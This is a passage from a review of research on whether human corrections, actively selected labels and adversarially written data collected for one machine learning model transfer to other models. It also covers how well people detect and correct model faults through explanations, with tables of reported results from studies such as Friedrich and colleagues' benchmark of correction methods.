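Developers can also transfer a correction by copying the whole change that fine-tuning made to a model's parameters and adding it to another version of the model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tested this with five successive checkpoints, or saved stages, from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. Adding the first checkpoint's fine-tuning change to the third checkpoint raised accuracy on maths problems from 24.4% to 32.0%, but adding it to the fifth lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%.

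These experiments transferred steering directions and fine-tuning changes between models, not human corrections. They still support placing internal features low in the table, because reusing a feature in another model requires a fitted map or a closely related model.

### Labels that one model selected

Labels from active learning remain correct whichever model trains on them, but the labelled examples no longer represent the data as a whole, because one model chose them. Margatina and Aletras call this the "test of time" in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) and note that datasets often stay in use longer than the models that helped to build them.

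Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested how well training data selected by one model works for a successor. They used three kinds of text classifier: a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word. Each started with the same randomly chosen 2.5% of a dataset and then selected more examples in rounds. The researchers then trained each kind of model on each of the three selections and on a random sample of the same size. They repeated this ten times on each of four datasets, using existing labels instead of live annotators.

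The table shows some of their results for training sets that contain 20% of the available texts. The models selected the texts they were most uncertain about.

| Model trained and dataset | Random sample | Own selection | SVM's selection | Other network's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film reviews | 67.2 | 67.0 | 65.1 | 65.8 |
| LSTM, subjective or objective | 86.7 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
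| CNN, types of question | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| CNN, customer reviews | 74.1 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 71.5 |

Across all the selection methods, training a model on data it had selected itself beat training it on random data in 60.9% of cases. When a different model selected the data, the figure was only 37.5%. It would be about 50% if selection made no difference, so another model's choices were on average slightly worse than random selection.

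The results differ by model, which the average doesn't show. When they used data that another model had selected by uncertainty, the SVM and the CNN each did better than with random data in 9 of 16 comparisons, but the LSTM did so in only 2 of 16. Many of the differences are smaller than one point, so each comparison is weak evidence on its own.

Transfer worked better for finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. On one dataset, a conditional random field, an older type of model, scored 77.6 when trained on random data, 79.1 on data it selected itself and 78.7 on data a neural network selected. The neural network scored 84.6 on random data, 84.9 on data it selected itself and 85.2 on data the older model selected.

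Margatina and Aletras suggest one reason selection makes so little difference in such experiments. Researchers usually clean a dataset before publishing it, which may make its examples more alike than those in raw data. Any two samples would then be similar, whichever model selected them.

### Does transfer work better with pretrained models?

Lowell and colleagues used models that had learned little or nothing from other text beyond the meanings of individual words. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used four datasets and three selection methods, and ran each combination 20 times, with up to 1,500 labels per run. They compared performance with that of random sampling over the whole run, not only at the end.

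| Model trained on the selection | Better than random | No significant difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, whole run | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Different model, whole run | 40 | 15 | 17 |
| Same model, after the first 500 labels | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| Different model, after the first 500 labels | 56 | 11 | 5 |

Corrections made for one model usually helped another, especially once there were more than 500 labels. Success also depended on the method for selecting examples. Choosing the most uncertain ones accounted for 11 of the 17 failures, while BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and varied, accounted for two.

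To explain the failures, Jelenić and colleagues measured how far two models' selections differ. In each round, they pair the texts that model A selected with those that model B selected, so that the total distance *d* between paired texts is as small as possible. The acquisition sequence mismatch is the average distance over all *T* rounds:

ASM = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> (1/|*B*<sub>t</sub>|) min Σ<sub>i</sub> *d*(*x*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>, *x*<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>)

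Here |*B*<sub>t</sub>| is the number of texts each model selects in round *t*, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing one model's texts with the other's. Suppose each model selects two texts. One pairing gives distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The first has the smaller total, 0.4, so the mismatch for that round is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

On all four datasets, transfer tended to be worse when the two models' selections differed more, but the correlations were only −0.11 to −0.38. These differences therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

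*σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) used a small network to select data for a much wider version of itself. It adjusted the training and the uncertainty estimates so that both stay similar as a network gets wider. On MNIST, the wide network was only 0.3 percentage points less accurate with the small network's selection than with its own. The two networks' rankings of the unlabelled images had a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.07 in the standard set-up. But in the standard set-up, the wide network's own selection did worse than random sampling, so matching it would not have helped.

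In another test, which used language models on news articles, the gap was only 0.14 percentage points. This result is weaker evidence because the models started with 5,000 labels and selected only 250 more, so a bad selection could do little harm.

### Questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people see a model's answers and try to write examples that it gets wrong. This is closer to correcting a model than active learning is, because people respond to the model's faults, although they usually see its answers without explanations.

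In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write questions about short passages and highlight the answers. They kept a question only if a model's answer overlapped too little with the highlighted one. They did this separately with BiDAF (an older network), BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 10,000 training questions for each.

First, each model was retrained on its original data from a different random starting point. The new copies gave exactly the right answer to between 12% and 19% of the test questions that the originals had answered wrongly. Some of the faults people find are therefore accidents of a single training run and would disappear if the same model were retrained on the same data.

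They then trained each model on each set of questions. The first three columns of results show F1 scores on questions that had fooled RoBERTa, and the last shows RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions.

| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.5 | 23.0 | 22.1 | 82.8 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 13.5 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 80.0 |
| Written to fool BERT | 15.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 75.1 |
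| Written to fool RoBERTa | 16.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 72.1 |

RoBERTa learned almost as much from questions that had fooled BiDAF, a much weaker model, as from questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself. This suggests that questions collected against one model can still be useful after a stronger model replaces it. BiDAF learned very little from any of the adversarial questions, including those that had fooled it.

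RoBERTa may have benefited from harder questions in general, since questions that fool a model tend to involve more paraphrasing and more steps of reasoning. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that BiDAF and RoBERTa have the same faults.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adversarial data also helps a model with questions that weren't written to fool one. Crowdworkers were randomly assigned to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write questions without a model, all using the same passages. The study involved 984 workers, including those who checked the questions.

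RoBERTa wasn't one of the models the workers tried to fool, so its results show how well the data works for a different model. On new questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 71.2 when trained on BERT-fooling questions and 65.3 when trained on the same number of ordinary ones. But on 11 of 12 question sets from other sources, it gave fewer exactly correct answers when trained on the BERT-fooling questions. The exception was DROP, whose questions people had also written to fool a model.

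The problem seems to be the narrow range of the questions rather than the change of model, since BERT also did worse with them on all 12 sets. Workers who tried to fool BERT wrote fewer questions about dates, probably because they noticed that BERT was good at them. In the validation data, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. A successor that is worse at dates than BERT would therefore have little chance to improve at them.

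### Twenty rounds instead of one

A single round of data collection covers only one model's faults. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected natural language inference data over 20 rounds. One group of crowdworkers wrote sentences without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences about the same ten passages.

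Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but the updated model's data was best by the end. Wallace and colleagues then trained ALBERT, a newer model that had played no part in the collection. On a test that experts had written, its accuracy was:

- 69.1% without any of the new data
- 83.1% with sentences written without a model
- 84.6% with sentences written to fool the fixed model
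- 85.8% with sentences written to fool the updated model

This is one of the most direct tests of a successor model, and it shows a modest benefit. Most of ALBERT's gain came from having any data about the ten passages. The same budget would also buy about twice as many ordinary examples as adversarial ones, though ordinary data had stopped helping much by the later rounds. On two tests with other passages, RoBERTa did about equally well with all three kinds of data.

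### Do shared data and shared shortcuts help?

A correction should be most useful to a second model that would otherwise make the same mistake. If the shortcut is in the training data, like the swatches in Decoy MNIST, the same annotations may help every network trained on that data. Two models pretrained on the same text could also benefit from the same corrections, because they may have learned the same misleading associations.

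A correction made for one model may not help another, even when both use the same data. In the toy task with coloured images, an objection to the corners would have corrected Ross and colleagues' neural network but only reinforced what one of Teso and Kersting's linear classifiers was already doing.

Tests with pretrained models support the same conclusion. ELECTRA has the same architecture and pretraining data as BERT, but it learned by spotting replaced words instead of filling in missing ones. Yet Jelenić and colleagues found that training ELECTRA on data selected by BERT worked worse than training it on random data in 5 of 12 cases, more than for any other pair. When BERT was trained on ELECTRA's selections, this happened in only 2 of 12 cases. The mismatch between two models' selections is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference.

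Transfer worked better between Bergna and colleagues' narrow and wide networks, and between related Qwen models. But models in the same family usually have similar designs and training methods as well as similar data. None of these experiments varies the pretraining data while keeping everything else the same, so they can't isolate its effect.

The results on selected labels are also only indirect evidence about explanation feedback. Selected labels can harm a successor because they are an unrepresentative sample of the data. An objection to snow doesn't have this problem, because snow is irrelevant to whether the animal is a husky, whichever model is in use. Explanation feedback might therefore transfer better than selected labels. But it might also transfer worse, because a correct label gives any model information about the task, while an objection to snow is no help to a model that already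 ignores it.

Researchers could test directly whether corrections transfer by collecting people's corrections to one model's explanations and using them to train a second model. They could then compare the result with training the second model on corrections to its own explanations, and with training it on no corrections.

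## How well do people find and correct a model's faults?

Most of the corrections described so far came from stored annotations, except in studies such as those of Clarify and FIND. Someone correcting a real model first has to notice that something is wrong, and their change may not help.

### Can people tell what a model has learned?

Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep learning course. The students watched a model learn to classify black-and-white images of 3×3 pixels. They knew the correct rule, that an image is positive if both top corners are white.

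Each of the three sessions had five rounds and used the same images and predictions, with three wrong predictions followed by two right ones. The first session had no explanations. In the other two, the model's explanation highlighted the two most relevant pixels, which settled on the top corners in one session but never did in the other.

| Students who | No explanations | Explanations reached the rule | Explanations never reached the rule |
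|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the model had learned the correct rule | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Believed it had learned to classify images correctly | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Wanted to test it on ten more images | 82% | 71% | 41% |

In the first row, the percentages stand for 6, 11 and 2 students. The students reacted sensibly, but the test was easy because they all saw all three sessions and only the highlighted pixels changed.

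In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied people as they trained a model. They analysed data from 36 crowdworkers, who judged from census profiles whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The model, a logistic classifier, selected the profiles for which its predictions were least certain and retrained after every answer.

The researchers randomly assigned the crowdworkers to three groups of 12. The first group saw only the profile, the second also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to it. Each worker gave 20 answers to an early model, which had started with two labelled examples, and 20 to a late model, which had been trained on about 200 correct labels.

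| | Profile only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the early model (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| Trust in the late model (1 to 5) | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.99 |
| Mental workload, early model (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.71 | 3.00 |
| Mental workload, late model (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.67 | 3.14 |
| Answers that matched the model's, early | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Answers that matched the model's, late | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
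| Correct answers, early | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct answers, late | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Final accuracy of the early model | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Final accuracy of the late model | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

Only the group that saw explanations trusted the late, better model more than the weak one. Its change in trust differed significantly from that of the group that saw only profiles (*p* = 0.03). Both groups trusted the late model about equally, so the explanations mainly made people warier of the weak model. This is still useful, because someone who can't tell a weak model from a good one doesn't know when to stop training.

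Explanations didn't lead to better models. Whatever people saw, the 20 answers raised the early model's accuracy by 12 to 14 points and barely raised the late model's.

### Anchoring on the model's answer

The group with explanations also agreed with the model most often. When people's judgements stay too close to an answer they have already seen, psychologists call it anchoring. This is a particular problem in active learning, because annotators label cases the model is unsure of, where its answer is least reliable.

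Ghai and colleagues used 20 practice profiles to measure how much each person knew about the task. Seeing an explanation, rather than only the prediction, helped people who had done well in practice give more correct answers. It made those who had done poorly less accurate and more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. The researchers had expected explanations to help most when people knew little about the task.

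These effects were only just significant (*p* = 0.03 for correct answers and 0.05 for wrong agreement). The study had 12 people per group and made many comparisons, so the effects need to be replicated in a larger study. The anchoring had no measurable effect on the accuracy of the final models.

### Workload and frustration

Average workload was about 0.9 points higher with explanations than with profiles alone, but the increase was significant only for people with some knowledge of AI, perhaps because they studied the charts more carefully. Explanations also made the task less satisfying for people who said they don't enjoy demanding thinking.

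Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe two studies from 2020 that reached opposite conclusions about how giving feedback affects people's trust in a model. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations of a poor model reduced trust, but that people regained some of it if they could correct the model. People were most frustrated when they saw explanations but could not respond. Honeycutt and colleagues found that giving feedback lowered trust, even when the model improved afterwards. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore consider it safer to ask developers or domain experts for corrections than to ask customers, unless only customers can supply the missing knowledge.

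### What people want to correct

Ghai and colleagues also invited people to comment on the explanations. They received 258 comments, of which 142 contained usable feedback:

- 81 asked for a feature to count more or less, such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less"
- 28 asked to remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect
- 12 compared or ranked several features
- 10 described combinations, for example that working hours matter less in farming
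- 11 were about the model's overall logic or about changes in its explanations

CAIPI's corrections, which reject a feature as irrelevant, would cover at most 28 of these 142 comments. Most people wanted to adjust a feature's influence, and they usually said whether to raise or lower it, but not by how much. The typical comment mentioned only one feature, so it would be a mistake to treat the features people didn't mention as approved.

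The program stored the comments but didn't train on them, so the study shows what people want to tell a model but not whether their comments would have improved it.

### Does the order of examples matter?

People's early impressions of a model could influence their later corrections. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research by Nourani and colleagues (2021), in which people who first saw a model succeed relied on it too much later, and those who first saw it fail underestimated it. But the participants couldn't correct the model, and they chose for themselves which examples to look at.

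Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments that were closer to real correction. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed the part of the image a model had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. There was no model, and the researchers had placed the boxes.

The first experiment had 359 participants, who each saw 40 images. For every participant, 60% of the boxes were right. The wrong ones came mostly in the first half for one group, mostly in the second half for another, and evenly throughout for the third. The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections, as participants' boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the face in every group.

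The order in which people saw the model's errors mattered most clearly on hard images where the model's box was wrong. Among people who had seen most of the errors early, the final box overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Perfect corrections would have averaged 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes already covered a quarter of the face. Seeing errors early therefore seems to have made people slightly less likely to follow the model, though all three groups reported nearly the same trust in it.

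In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the researchers had updated the model in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone, and in it all three groups covered 78% of the face on average. Accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how closely people followed the model in the second.

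This result is reassuring, and the samples were much larger than in most studies of this kind. But the participants knew they were looking for a face, and everyone knows what a face looks like. Order might matter more when people are unsure what a good explanation looks like.

Ordinary mistakes had a larger effect than order. In the first experiment, when the box on a hard image was already right, the participants' final boxes overlapped it by only 67% on average, so some people had evidently dragged a correct box off the face.

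### Do the corrections improve the model?

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested their email sorter, EluciDebug, with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The classifier had to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. It started with ten labelled messages, and participants had 30 minutes to improve it, with another 1,185 messages available.

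In one group, 37 people could only label messages. The other 40 could also see which words the classifier used, add or remove words, and change a word's importance by dragging a bar. EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability of word *n* in topic *c* as

Pr(*w*<sub>n</sub> | *c*) = (*p*<sub>nc</sub> + *F*<sub>nc</sub>) / (Σ<sub>x</sub> *p*<sub>xc</sub> + Σ<sub>x</sub> *F*<sub>xc</sub>)

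Here *F*<sub>nc</sub> is the number of times the word appears in the training messages on that topic, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. The number *p*<sub>nc</sub> is normally 1, so that no word has a probability of zero. Dragging a bar upwards raises *p*<sub>nc</sub>, as if the word had appeared more often.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which appear 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and "goalie" accounts for three of those. With *p* at 1 for every word, the probability of "goalie" is (1 + 3)/(10 + 40) = 0.08. If a user raises *p* for "goalie" to 6, the probability doubles to (6 + 3)/(15 + 40) ≈ 0.16. When the user labels more messages, EluciDebug rescales *p* so that the correction keeps its influence.

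| | Labels only | Explanations and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score with selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Gain in F1 per action, selected words | 0.16 points | 0.34 points |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Each action by the group with explanations achieved about twice as much as one by the labelling group, and the group with explanations built better classifiers from selected words. But the program limited the labelling group's classifier to ten words at a time. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on all the words in the labelled messages, as many text classifiers do, half an hour of plain labelling gave the best result. Corrections are therefore most useful when there are few messages to label or when labelling is slow.

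The group with explanations scored 52% higher on understanding. Most of the difference came from words that influenced the classifier but had no obvious connection to the topic. The 52% figure probably overstates how much the group had learned, because it also had a chart of the important words during the test. Neither group understood well that the number of messages in each folder affected the predictions.

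Unlike Ghai and colleagues, Kulesza and colleagues found no difference in perceived workload and little sign of anchoring. On average, people removed 7.4 of the classifier's ten initial words, perhaps because it is easier to reject an odd word than to judge a stranger's income.

### When each change looks right

EluciDebug immediately shows users the effect of every change. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, suspected that this kind of feedback could mislead people, because changes that each look right can together produce a worse model.

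Twenty-five people with machine learning training or experience each worked on a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The program showed 56 words one at a time, along with the classifier's F1 scores with and without each word, measured on 100 other reviews. If the person judged a word irrelevant, the program deleted it and retrained the classifier.

Participants deleted about 28 words on average. The score they could see rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but the score on 2,500 reviews they hadn't seen fell from 0.774 to 0.763. Someone who keeps the changes that help on 100 particular reviews will end up with some that help only on those reviews.

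Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not significant (*p* = 0.23), so the safest reading is that the corrections didn't help. (That *p*-value doesn't quite fit the other reported figures, since an average fall of 0.011 among 25 people, with a standard deviation of 0.019, would usually be significant.) Simulations with other datasets and classifiers also showed no reliable overall gain.

The participants didn't simply follow the score. In a separate experiment, 100 crowdworkers judged words alongside made-up scores, and Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to their decisions:

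log-odds of "relevant" = −1.30 + 1.06 Δ*S* + 3.46 |*P*| − 0.62 Δ*S* |*P*|

Δ*S* is the improvement in the score when the classifier uses the word, and |*P*| is how strongly positive or negative the word is in a sentiment dictionary. Both are on comparable scales. In people's judgments, |*P*| counted about three times as much as Δ*S*, and the ratio was similar for the 25 practitioners. People therefore relied mostly on what they already believed about words, even when shown evidence about the model.

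This experiment's result is better evidence against adjusting a working model word by word than against correcting a known fault. It didn't test removing a serious shortcut, because nobody had planted one and the hidden reviews came from the same source as the training data. Participants could only delete words, and only from the 56 most informative of about 6,460 words and phrases. Removing half of those would be more likely to hurt a sound classifier than to help it.

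### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The participants in most of these studies had a good idea of what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. They planted shortcuts in training data, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation:

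- attributions
- concept activation, which measures how sensitive a model is to a chosen concept, such as stripes
- rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction

None of the explanation methods worked well when the user didn't already know about the shortcut, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. This makes sense for attributions, because a heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what matters about them. If it highlights the background, the model might be using the scenery, the colour or the blur. With concept activation, the user has to think of "blur" before testing for it.

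Attributions also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models that didn't rely on it, so a person could spend time correcting a fault that doesn't exist.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to score different kinds of explanation on this task and concludes, more optimistically, that some may reveal unknown shortcuts. But even if a program can measure a difference between two sets of explanations, a person might not notice it.

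People sometimes discover faults that nobody had predicted, such as the sugar beet network's reliance on agar and the weak spots in ImageNet, but these were faults a person could see and name. When faults are harder to see, an explanation that shows no problem is weak evidence that the model is sound.

### Reasons given without seeing a model

Someone who marks examples before training can't anchor on a model's answer or act on a false alarm from its explanations, but their own explanations may be incomplete. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite research by Miller (2019) that found people's explanations are selective, and annotators often select different things. Carton and colleagues deliberately damaged marks and found that such omissions can matter a lot.

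Wu and colleagues describe a study by Das and colleagues in which ordinary users named useful words without seeing how the model performed. Their words helped less than an ideal list would have, and some training methods that used the words did worse than methods that ignored them.

Participants' comments in Ghai and colleagues' study suggest that seeing an explanation can fill some of these gaps. People who saw only the prediction mostly commented on the job of the person it was about, although job wasn't always the model's most important feature. People who saw the explanation, a chart of features, commented on a much wider range of features. But only one of them asked for a feature that the chart didn't show, so the explanation also limited what they thought about.

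Asking several people partly remedies incomplete marks, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend relying on groups instead of individuals for corrections too. This should work well when people make different mistakes. It is less likely to remove anchoring, because everyone sees the same model's answer and may lean the same way. It also would not help much when nearly everyone makes the same omission, for example by thinking only of the job.

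None of these studies compared people who marked reasons in advance with people who corrected a trained model on the same task, so they can't show which group makes fewer mistakes. Ghai and colleagues suggest combining the advantages by having people make their own judgement before they see the explanation. Their first answer would then be free of anchoring, and they could still notice something they had missed when they read the explanation, though each example would take more work.

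## Which timing gives the better model?

A fair test of the two timings would separately vary whether the person has seen a model and whether the correction is used to train a model from the start or to change an existing one. This gives four combinations.

| | Correction used from the start of training | Correction applied to a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Person has not seen a model | Ross and colleagues, Decoy MNIST; Zaidan and colleagues, film reviews; Joshi and colleagues, film reviews | Bekkemoen and Langseth, dogs and cats; Friedrich and colleagues, late switch-on |
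| Person has seen a model | Ribeiro and colleagues, text; Schramowski and colleagues, sugar beet; Kaushik and colleagues, questions written to fool BERT | Kulesza and colleagues, email; Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, FIND; Lee and colleagues, Clarify |

Some studies don't fit neatly into one row. Joshi and colleagues, for example, let a model choose which reviews the annotators would mark, but the annotators never saw that model.

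A made-up example shows why all four combinations matter. Suppose corrections from people who haven't seen a model give 80% accuracy when used from the start and 78% when applied to a trained model, while corrections from people who have seen one give 84% and 86%. Seeing the model adds 4 points when corrections are used from the start and 8 when they are applied later, an average of 6. Correcting late loses 2 points if people haven't seen the model and gains 2 if they have, an average of zero. Someone who compared only ordinary annotation (80%) with ordinary feedback (86%) could wrongly attribute the 6-point difference to timing, when on average it comes from seeing the model.

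For some models, the timing of a correction makes no difference. A naive Bayes classifier, like the one in EluciDebug, computes its probabilities directly from counts, so a given adjustment produces the same model whether it is made early or late. A neural network's parameters, however, depend on the course of its training, so early and late corrections can produce different networks.

Every cell of the table contains several studies, but they use different tasks, models and people, so their accuracies can't be compared. Friedrich and colleagues compare early and late correction using the same marks, and Kaushik and colleagues compare people who did and didn't see a model. No study seems to take people's feedback on a trained model's explanations and test whether it works better in a new training run or as a change to the existing model. No study seems to fill all four cells, either.

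### Six correction methods on three datasets

The benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues is the most thorough comparison of ways to apply a correction. It covers six methods:

- **RRR** is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- **RRR-G** applies the same kind of penalty to Grad-CAM maps.
- **RBR** also takes into account how much a change to a training example would change the model.
- **CDEP** separates the contribution of the marked region from that of the rest of the image, and penalises the former.
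- **HINT** rewards the network for attending to the relevant part, so its masks mark the digit or garment instead of the swatch.
- **CE** adds CAIPI's counterexamples, with random values in the marked region.

Two of the datasets are Decoy MNIST and a version of Fashion-MNIST with the same swatches. The third is a set of about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches next to some of the benign lesions act as a shortcut. The test photographs in this set contain no patches. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

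| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| CE | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

All six methods worked on Decoy MNIST, but HINT made no difference on the clothing images. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region isn't enough to stop a network from using the wrong one.

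No method raised accuracy on the skin lesions, and RBR lowered it by 8 points. The researchers also tested the networks on a second set, in which the benign lesions did have patches. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% on this set, 4.6 points more than on the set without patches, which suggests that it used them. A successful correction should shrink this gap. The gap shrank slightly with RRR-G and CDEP, to 3.9 and 4.4 points, and grew with the other four methods. Part of it may not be due to the patches, because the two sets contain different benign lesions, but these results offer little evidence that the corrections worked.

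The results on the decoy datasets are probably a little optimistic, because Friedrich and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by the model's accuracy on a test set with random swatches, which a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut wouldn't have.

### The wrong-reason score

Accuracy can't reveal a shortcut that is also present in the test data, so Friedrich and colleagues introduced a second measure, the wrong-reason score. It is the share of the marked irrelevant area that an explanation highlights:

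WR = (marked pixels with an attribution above a threshold) / (all marked pixels)

If an explanation highlights 12 of the 16 pixels in a swatch, the score is 12/16 = 0.75. A score of zero means the explanation highlights none of them, but it doesn't prove that the network uses the right features.

Corrections generally lowered the score, most when the score was based on the same type of explanation as the correction method. RRR, for instance, did best on input gradients, but it also lowered the score for Grad-CAM, so the improvement wasn't limited to the explanation used in training. CDEP and HINT hardly lowered the score. On the skin lesions, the score fell clearly even though accuracy didn't improve.

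### How good do the marks have to be?

Friedrich and colleagues also tested each method with worse marks. Incomplete marks covered half of the correct area, and arbitrary marks covered a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge, away from the swatch and the object. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no correction.

| Method | MNIST, correct | MNIST, half | MNIST, arbitrary | Fashion, correct | Fashion, half | Fashion, arbitrary |
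|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| CE | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

Their conclusion that incomplete marks are nearly as good as correct ones holds for RRR on Decoy MNIST, but with incomplete marks RRR-G lost about half of its gain there, and counterexamples lost two thirds. On the clothing images, counterexamples lost almost all of their gain. This happens because, when a program randomises only half of the swatch, the other half still reveals the answer in every counterexample.

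Oddly, HINT worked far better on the clothing images with half of each garment marked than with all of it marked. Its failure there may therefore have more to do with unstable training than with rewarding the right region.

Arbitrary marks should have no effect, since they contain no information about the shortcut. But with CDEP, they helped almost as much as correct marks on Decoy MNIST, so most of CDEP's gain on that dataset can't have come from the annotator's knowledge. With RBR, they made the model much worse. A developer who expects careless annotators would do better with RRR.

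RRR also needed masks on only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to overcome the swatches, while counterexamples needed considerably more. This is encouraging for annotation both before and after training, because a few dozen masks take little time to draw.

### Switching the correction on late

The experiment most relevant to timing turned on each correction method only after 50 epochs of ordinary training on the decoys. At that point, four methods added a penalty for marked regions to the loss, HINT added its reward term, and CE added counterexamples to the training set. Every method except CDEP and RBR restored test accuracy.

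With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply, then rose quickly. By that stage the network depended heavily on the swatches, so the new penalty was presumably much larger than the ordinary loss. Friedrich and colleagues report that training became difficult whenever the two terms differed greatly in size, and they suspect that RBR needed more tuning for the same reason.

Early correction was more reliable for RBR and CDEP, which both raised accuracy when they were active from the start. Timing seems to make no large difference for RRR, RRR-G and CE. HINT may have worked better late, since it failed on the clothing images when it was active from the start. The results appear only as curves, so exact comparison is hard. The networks corrected late also trained for longer in total.

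With the same marks, then, an early correction is usually at least as good as a late one.

### Simulated feedback replays earlier annotations

The benchmark's masks were ready before any network existed. Friedrich and colleagues call the number of masks the number of "explanatory interactions", but a program picked the masks at random before training. Both the early and the late corrections therefore fall under the combinations, among the four, in which people correct a model they haven't seen.

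Some simulations do respond to the model. In CAIPI's loop, the simulated annotator compares the set *E* of parts that the explanation highlights with a stored set *A* of irrelevant parts, and objects to the parts that are in both:

feedback = *A* ∩ *E*

Suppose the stored marks label the background and the signature in a photograph as irrelevant, and the explanation highlights the signature and a leg. The simulated annotator flags the signature. It can't flag anything outside *A*, whatever the explanation shows, so simulated feedback always consists of marks that were available before training.

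A simulation can still show that a model needs only some of the marks, or that it can use them late, but it can't show that people discover something by looking at a model, as they did with the agar under the sugar beet leaves. If all the stored marks are correct, the simulation also leaves out the errors people make when they trust the model too much.

People can give feedback that stored masks don't contain. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) reports that people who saw explanations in the income-prediction experiment rated explanations of correct predictions differently from explanations of incorrect ones (*p* < 0.01). The ratings differed for both the early and the late model, so a program could in principle learn from them, but the group had only 12 people.

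### A recent test with stored outlines

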